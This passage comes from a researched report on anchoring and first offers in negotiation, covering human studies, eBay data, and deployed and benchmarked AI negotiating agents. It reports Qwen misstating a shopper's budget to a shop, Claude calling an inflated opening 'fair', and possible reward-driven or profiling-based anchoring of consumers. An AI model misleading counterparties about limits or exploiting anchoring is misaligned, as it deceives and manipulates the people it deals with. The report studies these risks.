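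Lipp and colleagues report earlier findings that people who faced a strong anchor rated their own results as worse and were less willing to negotiate with the same person again. That dissatisfaction would hurt a seller who wants repeat business. It is hard to tell whether the harm eventually cancels the gain in price, because 357 of Petrowsky and colleagues' 374 effects come from one-off encounters.

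### Anger, power and the missing mechanism

Only 11 of the 90 studies had measured why first offers work, so Petrowsky and colleagues ran two large experiments with American participants recruited online. In the first, 1,052 people played the buyer of the pharmaceutical plant, with instructions to pay no more than $25 million. The seller, a script, opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Participants said how likely they thought an impasse was and how they felt about the relationship, then made a counteroffer. The script rejected anything below its opening offer, so a participant could make up to four counteroffers without seeing any concession. The second experiment put 1,069 people through the same procedure for the sale of a café, which involved several issues.

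Higher openings raised both the first and the last counteroffer in each experiment. They also made people expect an impasse and think worse of the relationship. However, the last counteroffer is only a proxy for a price, because the seller never changed their offer, which is unusual in a negotiation, and three of the four openings for the plant were above the buyer's limit.

After the bargaining, participants answered questions about eight possible mechanisms, and two stood out. People who saw a higher opening offer thought the seller was more powerful, and those who thought so offered more for the plant. People who saw a higher opening offer were also angrier, and anger was the best predictor of expected impasses and poor relations in both experiments. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2012) similarly found that extreme first offers offend recipients and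 cause them to walk away.

Surprisingly, the results contradicted part of each of the two classic explanations of anchoring. If selective accessibility were at work, a higher opening offer should have made buyers think more about the plant's good points, but they reported thinking about them less. If insufficient adjustment were at work, buyers who saw a higher opening should have felt more reluctant to move far from it, but they reported less reluctance. Buyers who dwelt on the plant's benefits or felt reluctant to move away did make higher counteroffers, as both explanations predict. But a high opening made those states of mind rarer, so they can't explain why it raised counteroffers. According to the paper's abstract, selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers, but that is difficult to reconcile with these results.

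Petrowsky and colleagues offer an explanation for each reversal and call both speculative. A buyer who answers 36 million with 22 has moved 14 million, while one who answers 26 with 20 has moved only 6, so the first buyer may feel they have moved far enough even though their offer is still too high. A buyer who is furious about the price may also be less willing to consider the plant's good points, such as its laboratories. People answered the questions after the bargaining, so they may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. People often don't know why a number affected them, as the estate agents' denials suggest, so a questionnaire is a poor way to find out.

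If perceived power does carry part of the effect, telling buyers that an agent opens high for every owner should weaken that part.

### Separating the number from the message

The earlier bargaining experiments can't show how much of a first offer's effect is anchoring in the strict sense. As de Haan and Linde (2022) point out in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, a recipient may reasonably infer something from the offer about the other side's limit or toughness. They designed a paid, preregistered experiment to separate anchoring from this kind of inference.

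A "producer" who alone knew her costs named a take-it-or-leave-it price to a "retailer" who alone knew what the product would resell for. Before naming her price, the producer had to say whether it would be above or below a given number. The number was random for some producers. For others, it came from the retailer they were selling to, or from a second retailer who shared the profit but had no say in the deal. The producers knew that both retailers wanted a low price.

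Each extra point in a random number raised the producer's price by about 0.22 points. Numbers from the retailers had at least as much effect, and it made no significant difference whether the person choosing the number had private information. Producers evidently did not discount a number just because it came from an opponent. With only about 30 producers in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between conditions, but it is the cleanest evidence here that anchoring still occurs when adversaries bargain.

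The retailers earned no more when they could choose the number than when nobody could. De Haan and Linde suggest that the retailers did not realise what they could gain. An agent that tried out opening offers over thousands of sales might well discover the gain.

De Haan and Linde also had their participants answer general-knowledge questions after seeing random numbers. People whose answers were more swayed by the numbers tended to be more swayed in the bargaining too. This suggests that a firm could learn how easily someone anchors in one setting and use that to personalise anchors in another. But a correlation in a laboratory is far from enough to make a usable prediction about a particular customer.

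Lipp and colleagues note that precise offers, such as €1,437, have a stronger anchoring effect than round ones, such as €1,400, apparently because people take the precision as a sign of competence. A human seller who names an exact figure has often done some research, but an agent can produce one without doing any.

### When there is more than a price to settle

First offers have less effect when the parties are negotiating several issues. In Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect on the deal was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The two-issue figure rests on only five studies, so the dip may not be meaningful. Their two experiments showed the same general pattern, with first offers affecting counteroffers less in the café negotiation, which had more issues, than in the plant negotiation.

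Making the first offer can be less of an advantage when a negotiation covers several issues. Suppose a supermarket chain's agent opens its yearly talks with a jam maker by asking for a 20 per cent price cut and delivery in March. If March also suits the jam maker, it learns that the two sides want the same delivery date. It can then pretend that March is a sacrifice and ask for a smaller price cut in return. In experiments by Loschelder and colleagues (2016), first movers whose offers revealed their priorities did worse than second movers when the recipients put their own interests first. Even without pretence, the recipient has more ways to respond when there are several issues. The jam maker might accept part of the price cut in exchange for faster payment, which may cost the chain little. It is also harder for the first mover to choose an ambitious figure for every issue at once.

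None of these complications arise when an agent sells a bicycle through a chat window. The parties negotiate only the price, they will probably never meet again, and the buyer may have little experience. An ambitious first offer works best under these conditions, but almost none of the evidence comes from such sales. All but 8 of the 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, where people rarely lose much from a bad deal. Only 6 of the 90 studies were preregistered.

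Most of the samples are also Western (77 of the 90 studies). Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* describes experiments in Thailand where the party that made the first offer again got the better deal, even when several issues were under negotiation. But Jiang and Ma (2019) found a clear disadvantage to going first in a small Chinese experiment, so the Thai result doesn't settle how well the findings hold outside Western countries.

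## Evidence from real markets

On eBay, strangers bargain with their own money over goods ranging from baseball cards to vehicles. A seller who turns on the Best Offer option posts a list price and lets buyers propose less. The seller can accept, refuse or counter, and each side can make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 25 million listings on which people bargained this way. Other researchers have since used eBay's records to work out how low a buyer should start.

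### The price of a low offer

Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, analysed over 26 million of these negotiations and found that the final price fell linearly as the buyer's first offer fell. According to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Schweinsberg works, the risk of impasse dips as offers go from 100 to 90 per cent of the list price, climbs steadily as they fall to 20 per cent, and then levels off. Weighing price against risk, Schweinsberg and colleagues put the best offer at 80 per cent of the list price across all products, with a range of 33 to 95 per cent depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minds losing the deal.

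In *Optimizing Counteroffers*, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) used the same records to estimate how buyers' offers related to both the price and the odds of a sale. About 45 per cent of the negotiations ended in a sale. Among those sales, each percentage-point reduction in the buyer's offer was associated with a price about 0.8 points lower. An offer ten points lower was also associated with a reduction of more than a third in the odds of a sale.

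An invented example shows why the best offer varies so much. Suppose a bookcase is on sale for $100, and an offer of $80 leads to a sale half the time, at an average price of $85. If Teichmann and colleagues' estimates also held for a single buyer who changed their offer, an offer of $60 would lead to a sale 29 per cent of the time, at an average of about $69. A buyer who values the bookcase at $120 would then do better to offer $80, with an expected gain of $17.50 compared with about $15 from offering $60, while a buyer who values it at $100 would do better to offer $60, with an expected gain of about $9 compared with $7.50 from offering $80.

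An agent has more reason than a person to start low, because it loses little when a deal fails. If five sellers have similar bookcases, it can offer each $60 in turn, with an 82 per cent chance that at least one accepts. Most people would give up after the second refusal. Advice to offer 80 per cent suits someone who wants one particular thing and has limited patience.

### Why these records can't isolate anchoring

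Much of the 0.8 figure could arise without any anchoring, even though it looks like an anchoring index. Suppose two sellers have identical jackets worth about $100, and one lists the jacket at $110 while the other lists it at $200. Each seller gets an offer of $90 and settles at $95. The first buyer offered 82 per cent of the list price and paid 86 per cent, while the second offered 45 per cent and paid 48 per cent. In percentage terms, the lower offer goes with the lower price almost point for point, although the offers didn't influence anyone's judgment.

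Sales in which the seller accepts the first offer at once also push the figure up, because the final price then equals the offer. These sales may help explain why Schweinsberg and colleagues found that final prices end up closer to buyers' first offers than to sellers' list prices, a pattern they call a "buyer bias".

Buyers who open low also differ from buyers who don't. They may want the item less, or have found a cheaper one, and so would have paid less and walked away more often whatever they offered first. In some of their negotiations, no price would have suited both sides, but that can't explain every failure. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, estimate that for the median product on eBay, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

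Both studies of buyers' offers measure everything relative to the list price, so they can't show how the list price itself affects a buyer. Their results are more relevant to a pensioner who gets a low offer from a buyer's agent than to the bicycle buyer who sees an asking price of $1,200.

### Offers that researchers chose

In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) avoided differences between buyers by making the offers themselves. They made 3,586 offers on eBay for trading cards worth roughly $10 to $20, setting the offers more or less at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the list price. Sellers accepted 1,550 offers, rejected 644 and countered 1,392. They accepted higher offers more often, so a low offer itself causes some refusals. However, the researchers designed the experiment to study how long sellers take to answer,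 not how far a low offer brings down the final price.

In about a million exchanges from eBay's records, Cotet and colleagues found that sellers generally took longer to reject a good offer than a bad one. Sellers who were slow to reject a first offer were also more likely to accept the buyer's second. A slow refusal therefore suggests that the offer was close to acceptable. An AI agent can record every delay to the second, while its own response times need not reveal anything. Cotet and colleagues also conclude that most sellers have no prepared plan and judge each offer as it arrives. People who have not set a limit beforehand are probably easier to anchor.

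Teichmann and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 213 people imagined selling a bicycle they had listed at $160. The buyer offered either $120 or $80. The table shows the sellers' average answers.

| | Buyer offers $120 | Buyer offers $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's reply | $141 | $131 |
| Seller's guess at the most the buyer would pay | $136 | $111 |
| Final price the seller expected | $136 | $116 |
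| Seller's estimate of the risk of impasse | 34% | 59% |

An offer $40 lower reduced the expected price by about $19, or 48 cents on the dollar, well below the 80 cents from eBay. Part of this drop is not anchoring, because sellers who got the low offer thought that the buyer's limit was $25 lower, which is a good reason to expect a lower price. The sellers also had no real bicycle to sell and no money at stake.

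Some sellers got an offer ten minutes after listing their bicycles, and others after two and a half weeks. The late offers lowered the expected price from about $130 to $123, and sellers accepted 14 late offers immediately but only 5 early ones. Few people would watch a listing for weeks to save seven dollars, but an AI agent could watch hundreds of listings at once.

### High asking prices

The strongest field evidence on asking prices comes from Swedish flat sales, where a higher asking price had no measurable effect on the sale price. Estate agents in Stockholm and Gothenburg used to list flats far below what they expected to get, to attract bidders. Their largest trade association then organised a switch to realistic prices, on different dates in different areas. *Underpricing Regimes in Housing Markets* (Österling, 2016) used those dates to separate the effect of the switch from other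 changes in the market. List prices rose by 15 per cent, but sale prices changed by between −3 and +2 per cent. A 1 per cent higher list price therefore added at most about 0.13 per cent to the sale price. The flats also attracted 24 per cent fewer visitors and 23 per cent fewer bidders.

This result suggests that a high opening price loses much of its effect where buyers compete in the open, but it does not rule out anchoring when two parties bargain alone. Swedish flats sell by open auction, so buyers can see what others are willing to pay, whereas a person chatting with an agent may see only the agent's figure. The whole market also changed at once, and buyers who knew about the change could adjust.

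High asking prices may also affect people outside the sale. *Do as essay, not as I do* (2026) estimates that overpriced American homes that fail to sell raise the list prices of other homes by 5.3 per cent on average. If agents filled a marketplace with inflated asking prices, a buyer who checked other listings before haggling would get a misleading idea of market prices, even if nobody paid the inflated ones.

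### Agents that bargain for large companies

The largest known use of negotiating agents is in buying from suppliers. Walmart uses software from Pactum to bargain by text with its suppliers' employees. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more people to bargain with these mostly small suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

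The agent acts for Walmart within limits the company sets beforehand. These limits cover payment, termination and the expansion of business, according to the Association for Supply Chain Management (ASCM). MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's AI agrees to terms for restocking cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement.

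ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing an article in Harvard Business Review, reports that the agent in Walmart's pilot reached a deal with 64 per cent of the 100 suppliers invited, saved an average of 1.5 per cent and won 35 more days to pay. ASCM gives later figures of 68 per cent for deals reached and 3 per cent for savings. A supplier that borrows at 10 per cent a year loses about 1 per cent of an invoice's value by waiting another 35 days. Both savings figures are below or near the bottom of the range that a Pactum founder gave Fortune (2021), which was a gain of 2.8 to 6.8 per cent in profitability per deal.

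No published figure shows how far the agent's first offers are from the terms it expects to get. The savings don't show this either, because many of the earlier terms had never been negotiated and even a moderate opening might have improved them. ASCM says suppliers can consider Walmart's opening offers at their own pace, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about three quarters of them preferred the chatbot to a person. Both facts are mildly reassuring, but a supplier may enjoy a quick, polite negotiation and still get a poor price.

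The practice has spread well beyond the pilot. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart was using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts. Pactum lists more than 50 large companies as customers and says one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

### A car dealer's chatbot

Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* describes how Zack Giacomelli texted "Quinn" at BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW. Quinn opened with an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot, that the offer was not valid and that the car was worth closer to 20,000. Giacomelli says he did not know he was dealing with AI. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

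The sales manager explained that the chatbot had used the amount Giacomelli still owed on his car loan as the buy-back price. The number was exact to the cent, which tends to make an offer look well researched, but it had nothing to do with the car's value. Quinn could name a price and arrange a sale, although the dealer at first refused to be bound by either. BMW Toronto says that in future only employees will present buy-back offers and customers will know when they are talking to AI.

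An error in the other direction might never have become public. If Quinn had offered 13,000, Giacomelli would probably have refused or haggled up to a price the dealer was happy with, and neither outcome would have been much of a news story. Reported incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents open with offers that are bad for the customer.

### Agents that bargain for shoppers

In November 2026, shoppers in China were posting screenshots in which Qwen, an AI assistant from the technology company Alibaba, asked online shops for discounts. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* (2026) reports that one shop asked customers to stop using Qwen to bargain repeatedly because its staff were struggling to cope, though it still welcomed ordinary haggling. One customer reported getting a 210-yuan pan for 180 yuan, but nobody has independently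 confirmed the sale. *“商家求顾客不要用AI砍价”上热搜* (Sun, 2026) reports that the discount took nearly half an hour of flattery. As in the theory of bargaining, the agent had an advantage here because it could send another message with little effort.

Sun also describes what may be the clearest public example of an agent's opening figure. A shopper wanted a coat priced at 463.9 yuan, and Qwen told the shop that the budget was 350, about 25 per cent less. The shop offered 30 yuan off, then 40. If the shopper then bought the coat for about 424 yuan, 350 was not their limit, and Qwen had misled the shop about their reservation price, which is worse than opening low.

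Naming a low figure didn't always help. In *“AI砍价”火了*, the reporter Chen (2026) had Qwen bargain for a robot vacuum cleaner priced at 3,099 yuan. Qwen wrote like an ordinary customer, saying the budget was 2,500 yuan and the order could go through that day. After about 25 minutes, the shop had suggested a cheaper model and offered some small extras, but no discount. Chen contacted the same shop the next day without Qwen and got the same extras. In Chen's other tests, official brand stores answered mostly with stock replies, while small independent shops were more willing to cut prices. If that is typical, the cost of consumers' agents will fall mainly on small sellers.

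Chen mentions other agents that negotiate with second-hand sellers and car dealers, and one that phones shops and hotels to bargain aloud. Someone who answers such a call has less time to think than someone reading a message. Meta's Muse, the agent in the Toronto keyboard sale, also negotiates for its users. No public statistics exist on the first offers that any of these services make.

### Anthropic's staff market

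Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives much better data, although both sides used agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Their agents then traded with each other on the company's messaging system, without asking anyone to approve deals, and agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

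Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, and the median price was only $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where the midpoint of 4 meant fair to both sides. People with the weaker agent apparently did not notice that they were doing worse.

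Some employees told their agents to bargain hard or start with a very low offer. Buyers who did so didn't pay significantly less. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for that. Because a higher asking price is one way of opening ambitiously, this adjustment may have hidden an effect of high first offers. But those sellers may also have had better things to sell, so it's unclear from the trial whether opening high raised the sale price.

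### The means to personalise an anchor

To set a personalised anchor, a firm needs data about a person and software that turns it into a number. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) found both on sale in a study of what the agency calls surveillance pricing. They reviewed documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that supply or advise on pricing and customer-profiling tools. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos.

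The tools can use a customer's location, past purchases, abandoned shopping carts, mouse movements and how much of a video the customer watches. Suppliers can combine such data to estimate how sensitive someone is to price and produce a personalised price, discount or quote. Some tools for sales between businesses can generate a targeted price within milliseconds for use in negotiating a quote. These prices come closest to a personalised anchor, and the person on the other side may be a small trader. Several suppliers claimed that their own tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent or their margins by 1 to 4 per cent.

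Most of this data concerns what people will pay rather than how easily a number sways them, but the two may be hard to separate in practice. In one of the FTC staff's examples, a dealer uses a customer's activity on a showroom screen to label them a first-time car buyer, infers that they may be "less savvy", and promotes particular loans and trade-in discounts to them. Earlier experiments found that opening figures had more influence on people who knew little about the other side's position, so a label like "first-time buyer" might be enough to identify people who are easy to anchor, without a psychological profile.

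But the car buyer is hypothetical, as are the study's other examples of how firms might use the tools. Some of the companies denied that their products set individual prices, and the staff did not suggest that anyone had broken the law. The findings were also preliminary. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by another commissioner, accused the outgoing majority of rushing out the summaries after a couple of months of receiving documents. The study is good evidence that the tools exist, but it does not show an agent using them to choose its first offer to a consumer.

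### Does any deployed agent do this to consumers?

There is no public record of a deployed AI agent using extreme first offers on consumers. The nearest case is Qwen's first offer of 350 yuan for the coat, which it made to a shop on a consumer's behalf. That offer was mild compared with those on eBay, where the average first offer was $118 and the average list price was $202.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that AI agents aren't exploiting anchoring. Giacomelli had reason to complain because the dealer withdrew a good offer. A customer who pays too much after a high opening sees only an agreed price, and people in Anthropic's trial didn't notice a disadvantage even when they reviewed their deals.

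The firms that run the agents could easily find out how opening offers affect results. In *Capture savings*, Pactum promises its clients a record of every offer, counteroffer and decision. For a consumer agent, a useful record would also include the firm's limit and target price, the customer data the agent used, and the conversations that ended after the first message. The target is needed to judge whether an opening was ambitious, and leaving out the abandoned conversations would make a high opening look more profitable than it was.

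Outside testers could detect personalised first offers without the firm's help. Testers with different profiles could ask for the same item on the same day and compare the offers, without buying anything. Measuring the effect of first offers on final prices would take far more work. If prices for similar items typically vary by 10 per cent, reliably detecting a 2 per cent difference between two opening offers takes roughly 400 completed sales at each. A large dealer could collect that data from its ordinary sales, but an outside tester would have to make about 800 purchases.

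Even a clear difference in price would not show whether customers were anchored or were responding reasonably to information in the opening offer. To find out, the firm could choose its opening offers at random and tell half of its customers that it had done so. If the opening offer still affected what those customers paid, that effect would be much closer to anchoring in the strict sense.

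## What AI agents do when they bargain with each other

Firms don't publish the opening offers their agents make, but researchers can have AI agents bargain with each other thousands of times while recording every offer and knowing both sides' limits. These simulations can help show whether agents open high without being told to, and whether doing so gets them better deals.

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller with every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller named a price, the buyer answered, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. Each agent knew its own reservation price and could look up past prices for the item. A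 deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the 600 cases, and the table shows the sellers' results in those cases.

| Seller | Opening price as a multiple of its limit | Part of the remaining gap conceded per round | Share of surplus when a deal was made | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
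| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 49.6% | 92.1% |

The seller that opened highest, o3, took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. But in experiments with people, an ambitious opening offer roughly doubled the odds of reaching no deal.

Bergemann and colleagues describe the winning strategy as aggressive anchoring followed by "calibrated concession". o3 conceded faster than any other seller, although that term sounds slow. In each round it gave up an average of 55 per cent of the gap between its current price and its limit. With a limit of $100, it would open at $304 and, at that rate, ask for $192 next, slightly below DeepSeek-V3's opening price of $197. In effect, o3 used one extra round to ask for a price that few buyers could accept.

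It is hard to tell how much that extra round contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 opened at almost the same level, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro took 15 points more of the surplus, probably because it conceded more slowly. The four sellers other than o3 opened at similar levels, so only o3's results support a very high opening, and o3 was a strong bargainer in general. It also took the largest share as a buyer, when the other side had already named a price. A cleaner test would have had the same model open at different prices.

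The tournament also doesn't show that agents open high unprompted, because every agent's instructions recommended anchoring with aggressive opening offers, using precise numbers and applying pressure. Four of the sellers then opened at about twice their limit, and o3 opened at three times its limit.

In the remaining 200 cases the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues link this to o3's aggressive anchoring. But o3's first offers as a buyer were typical, at 39 per cent below the asking price compared with 34 to 40 per cent for the other models. It differed more by conceding the least of the five, which evidently can push another agent into a loss even without an unusually low first offer.

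### How an agent could learn to anchor

An agent can learn to use anchoring without any knowledge of it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviour, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose developers train the bicycle seller's agent, which has a limit of $700, by having it attempt the same sale eight times. It opens at $900 in four attempts and sells for $850 each time, a profit of $150. In the other four it opens at $1,200. One attempt fails and three sell for $920, for an average profit of $165 across all four.

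The three sales at $920 score highest, so training makes the agent more likely to open at $1,200. If two of the four high openings had failed, their average profit would have been $110, and training would have favoured opening at $900. The score is the same whether a buyer paid more because she took the high price as a sign of a good battery or because she anchored on it, so training reinforces the high opening in both cases.

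Bergemann and colleagues trained agents this way, comparing eight attempts at each negotiation, but the training did not make the agents bargain harder. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, again with strategic advice in its instructions. The model then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward for its share of the surplus, with smaller rewards for valid and consistent moves.

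When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger Qwen3 originally took 39 per cent of the surplus in negotiations that ended in a deal. Imitation made it bargain harder, which raised that share to 58 per cent but cut the proportion of negotiations ending in a deal from 97 to 49 per cent. With failed negotiations counted as zero, its average share fell from about 38 to 29 per cent. The reward stage then raised the deal rate to 99 per cent and brought the seller's share back to 40 per cent.

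Imitation raised the smaller Qwen3's take as a seller from about 26 to 43 per cent of the available surplus, counting failed deals, but the reward stage, which was supposed to raise profit, cut it back to 25 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a scoring rule that gave no profit points for either a sensible refusal or a loss-making deal, which pushed the models towards closing deals. They call the work a pilot study, and it is weak evidence about what a well-designed reward would teach.

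They also cite a more successful attempt by Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained neural networks on past eBay negotiations. The resulting buyers did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. These agents exchanged only offers and learned from rewards rather than written advice. This is the best evidence here that pursuing profit alone can lead an agent to make extreme opening offers.

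A low opening offer on eBay can get a buyer a better price even if it doesn't anchor sellers, because a patient buyer can use it to find those who are eager to sell. An agent could learn to open aggressively to find these sellers and also profit from anchoring as a side effect. Its developers might never notice the difference between the two effects. A language model could also pick up the tactic before it is trained to bargain, since the text it learned from probably includes a lot of advice to make the first offer and start high.

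### Opening high and holding

More recent models seem to open high with less encouragement. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test in which an AI agent negotiates a price with a scripted program. The program has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance, and a language model puts its moves into words. The agent gets a limit and the rules of the negotiation, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not prescribe its broader behaviour. Each of 13 models ran the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller.

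They sorted the models into five styles. The shares below are for negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Style | Models | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and hold | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64–72% |
| Balanced | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 | 61–64% |
| Anchor and concede | Grok 4.20, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52–61% |
| Accepter | GPT-5.4 | 54% |
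| Refuser | GPT-4o-mini | 36% |

In one sample negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling an item for which it would accept no less than 49.6, and the buyer would pay at most 82.6. The agent opened at 88, which it called "a fair starting point". It came down to 83 and then, two rounds later, to 79, pointing out each time that it had made a concession. The buyer accepted 79, which gave Claude 89 per cent of the surplus. Nothing Claude said about price was clearly false, though calling 88 fair was a claim about the price as well as a request for it.

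GPT-4o-mini opened even higher for its circumstances, at 90 when its minimum was 30.9 and the buyer would pay up to 51.6. It did not lower its price and ended the negotiation after one counteroffer, so the high opening gained it nothing. It reached a deal in only 52 per cent of all the cases where one was possible, while every other model did so in at least 95 per cent.

In all four of Zhang and colleagues' sample negotiations, the seller opened above the buyer's limit. One seller, GPT-5.4, started at 55 and sold for 29.72. The buyer's limit was 29.7 and GPT-5.4's own was 17.8, so it took nearly all the surplus, though the paper presents it as having given its surplus away. Its "accepter" label seems to describe that sale poorly, although its average share over all its deals was low.

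The models' results as sellers and as buyers give a rough idea of how many deals are lost to hard bargaining. Twelve of the 13 took a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as sellers. None closed more deals as a seller, and most closed fewer. Claude Opus 4.7 made a deal in 99.8 per cent of feasible cases as a buyer and 96.5 per cent as a seller, but its share of the surplus in completed deals was 13.6 points higher as a seller.

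The loss was larger for GLM-5.1, which reached a deal in 100 per cent of negotiations as a buyer and 90.2 per cent as a seller. Of every $100 in available surplus, it took about $4 more when selling than when buying, while the other side got about $14 less. The difference of about $10 was lost in failed deals. As in the earlier invented sale, the agent gained while the two sides together lost, although GLM-5.1's gain was small.

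These figures compare selling with buying, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of opening high. The three models that gained most from being the seller, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, also opened highest as sellers, averaging at least 78 on a 100-point price scale. The typical bargaining zone was about 25 points wide and lay near the middle of the scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned that sellers ask for a lot, but they can't rule out that the limits on allowed prices favoured sellers.

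These results seem to conflict with the tournament, where o3, the seller that conceded fastest, did best. In TERMS-Bench, Grok 4.20 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro also opened high and came down quickly, but they did worse than the agents that held their price. When Doubao made the first offer as a seller, it typically finished within about two rounds, compared with five for GLM-5.1. Perhaps o3 could concede quickly and still do well because it started so much higher than its rivals. An agent that opens only moderately high has to defend its price to gain much from its opening offer.

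Each model's style changed little with its counterpart. On the measures Zhang and colleagues used, models differed from each other two to eight times as much as a single model varied across six types of counterpart. So a developer could probably learn a good deal about how an agent bargains before releasing it, at least if facing people doesn't change its behaviour more than facing the scripted program did.

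### Patience matters more than going first

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the simulated supply-chain study, included nine models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers told the agents the profit formulas and how much each round of delay would cost each side, but not what to offer.

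Those delay costs accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split. The AI model's capability, the level of demand and who made the first proposal together accounted for the other 10 per cent. This is roughly what Rubinstein's bargaining model predicts, and it is consistent with the finding that people gain little on average from going first. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a high opening offer, because the researchers varied who opened but not how ambitious the opening offer was.

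The delay cost was only a number in the agent's instructions, so a firm in a hurry can still tell its agent to bargain as if waiting cost nothing. A human negotiator would have to fake that patience, while the agent just follows the instruction. A rule about opening prices would not remove this advantage.

The choice of model also mattered. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers took 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max created almost as much value as the other top models but kept only 27 per cent of it when selling to models from other companies. A firm that picks the most capable model may therefore not get the toughest seller.

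The agents' messages, as well as their numbers, affected the outcome. When the researchers removed the messages and allowed only formal offers, the buyer's share among copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 per cent. Looking only at an agent's opening figure would miss this effect.

### Warm agents and agents that give in

Some evidence seems to favour gentler tactics. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, in which 286 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that then held 182,812 negotiations with each other. The researchers found that warm agents did better than ruthless ones, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming value.

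However, an agent can be warm and still make an ambitious first offer. It can thank the buyer for her interest in a bicycle and ask for $1,200. Claude Opus 4.6 was polite throughout the sale in which it took 89 per cent of the surplus. The competition is good evidence against rudeness, but it doesn't show that a friendly agent should open near the price it expects.

Being accommodating on price, however, went badly in the tournament. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67 per cent of its remaining gap in each round, the most of any model. It took only 24 per cent of the surplus and had the lowest deal rate, at 86 per cent. In the supply-chain study, the three weakest models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B, accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the three strongest never did.

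The stronger models in TERMS-Bench rarely made such errors, but they made poor use of what they learned about the other side. Some versions of the scripted counterpart gave honest verbal clues to their stance, and others hid it. All 13 models did worse when they had the clues. The shares of the surplus won by Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each fell by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

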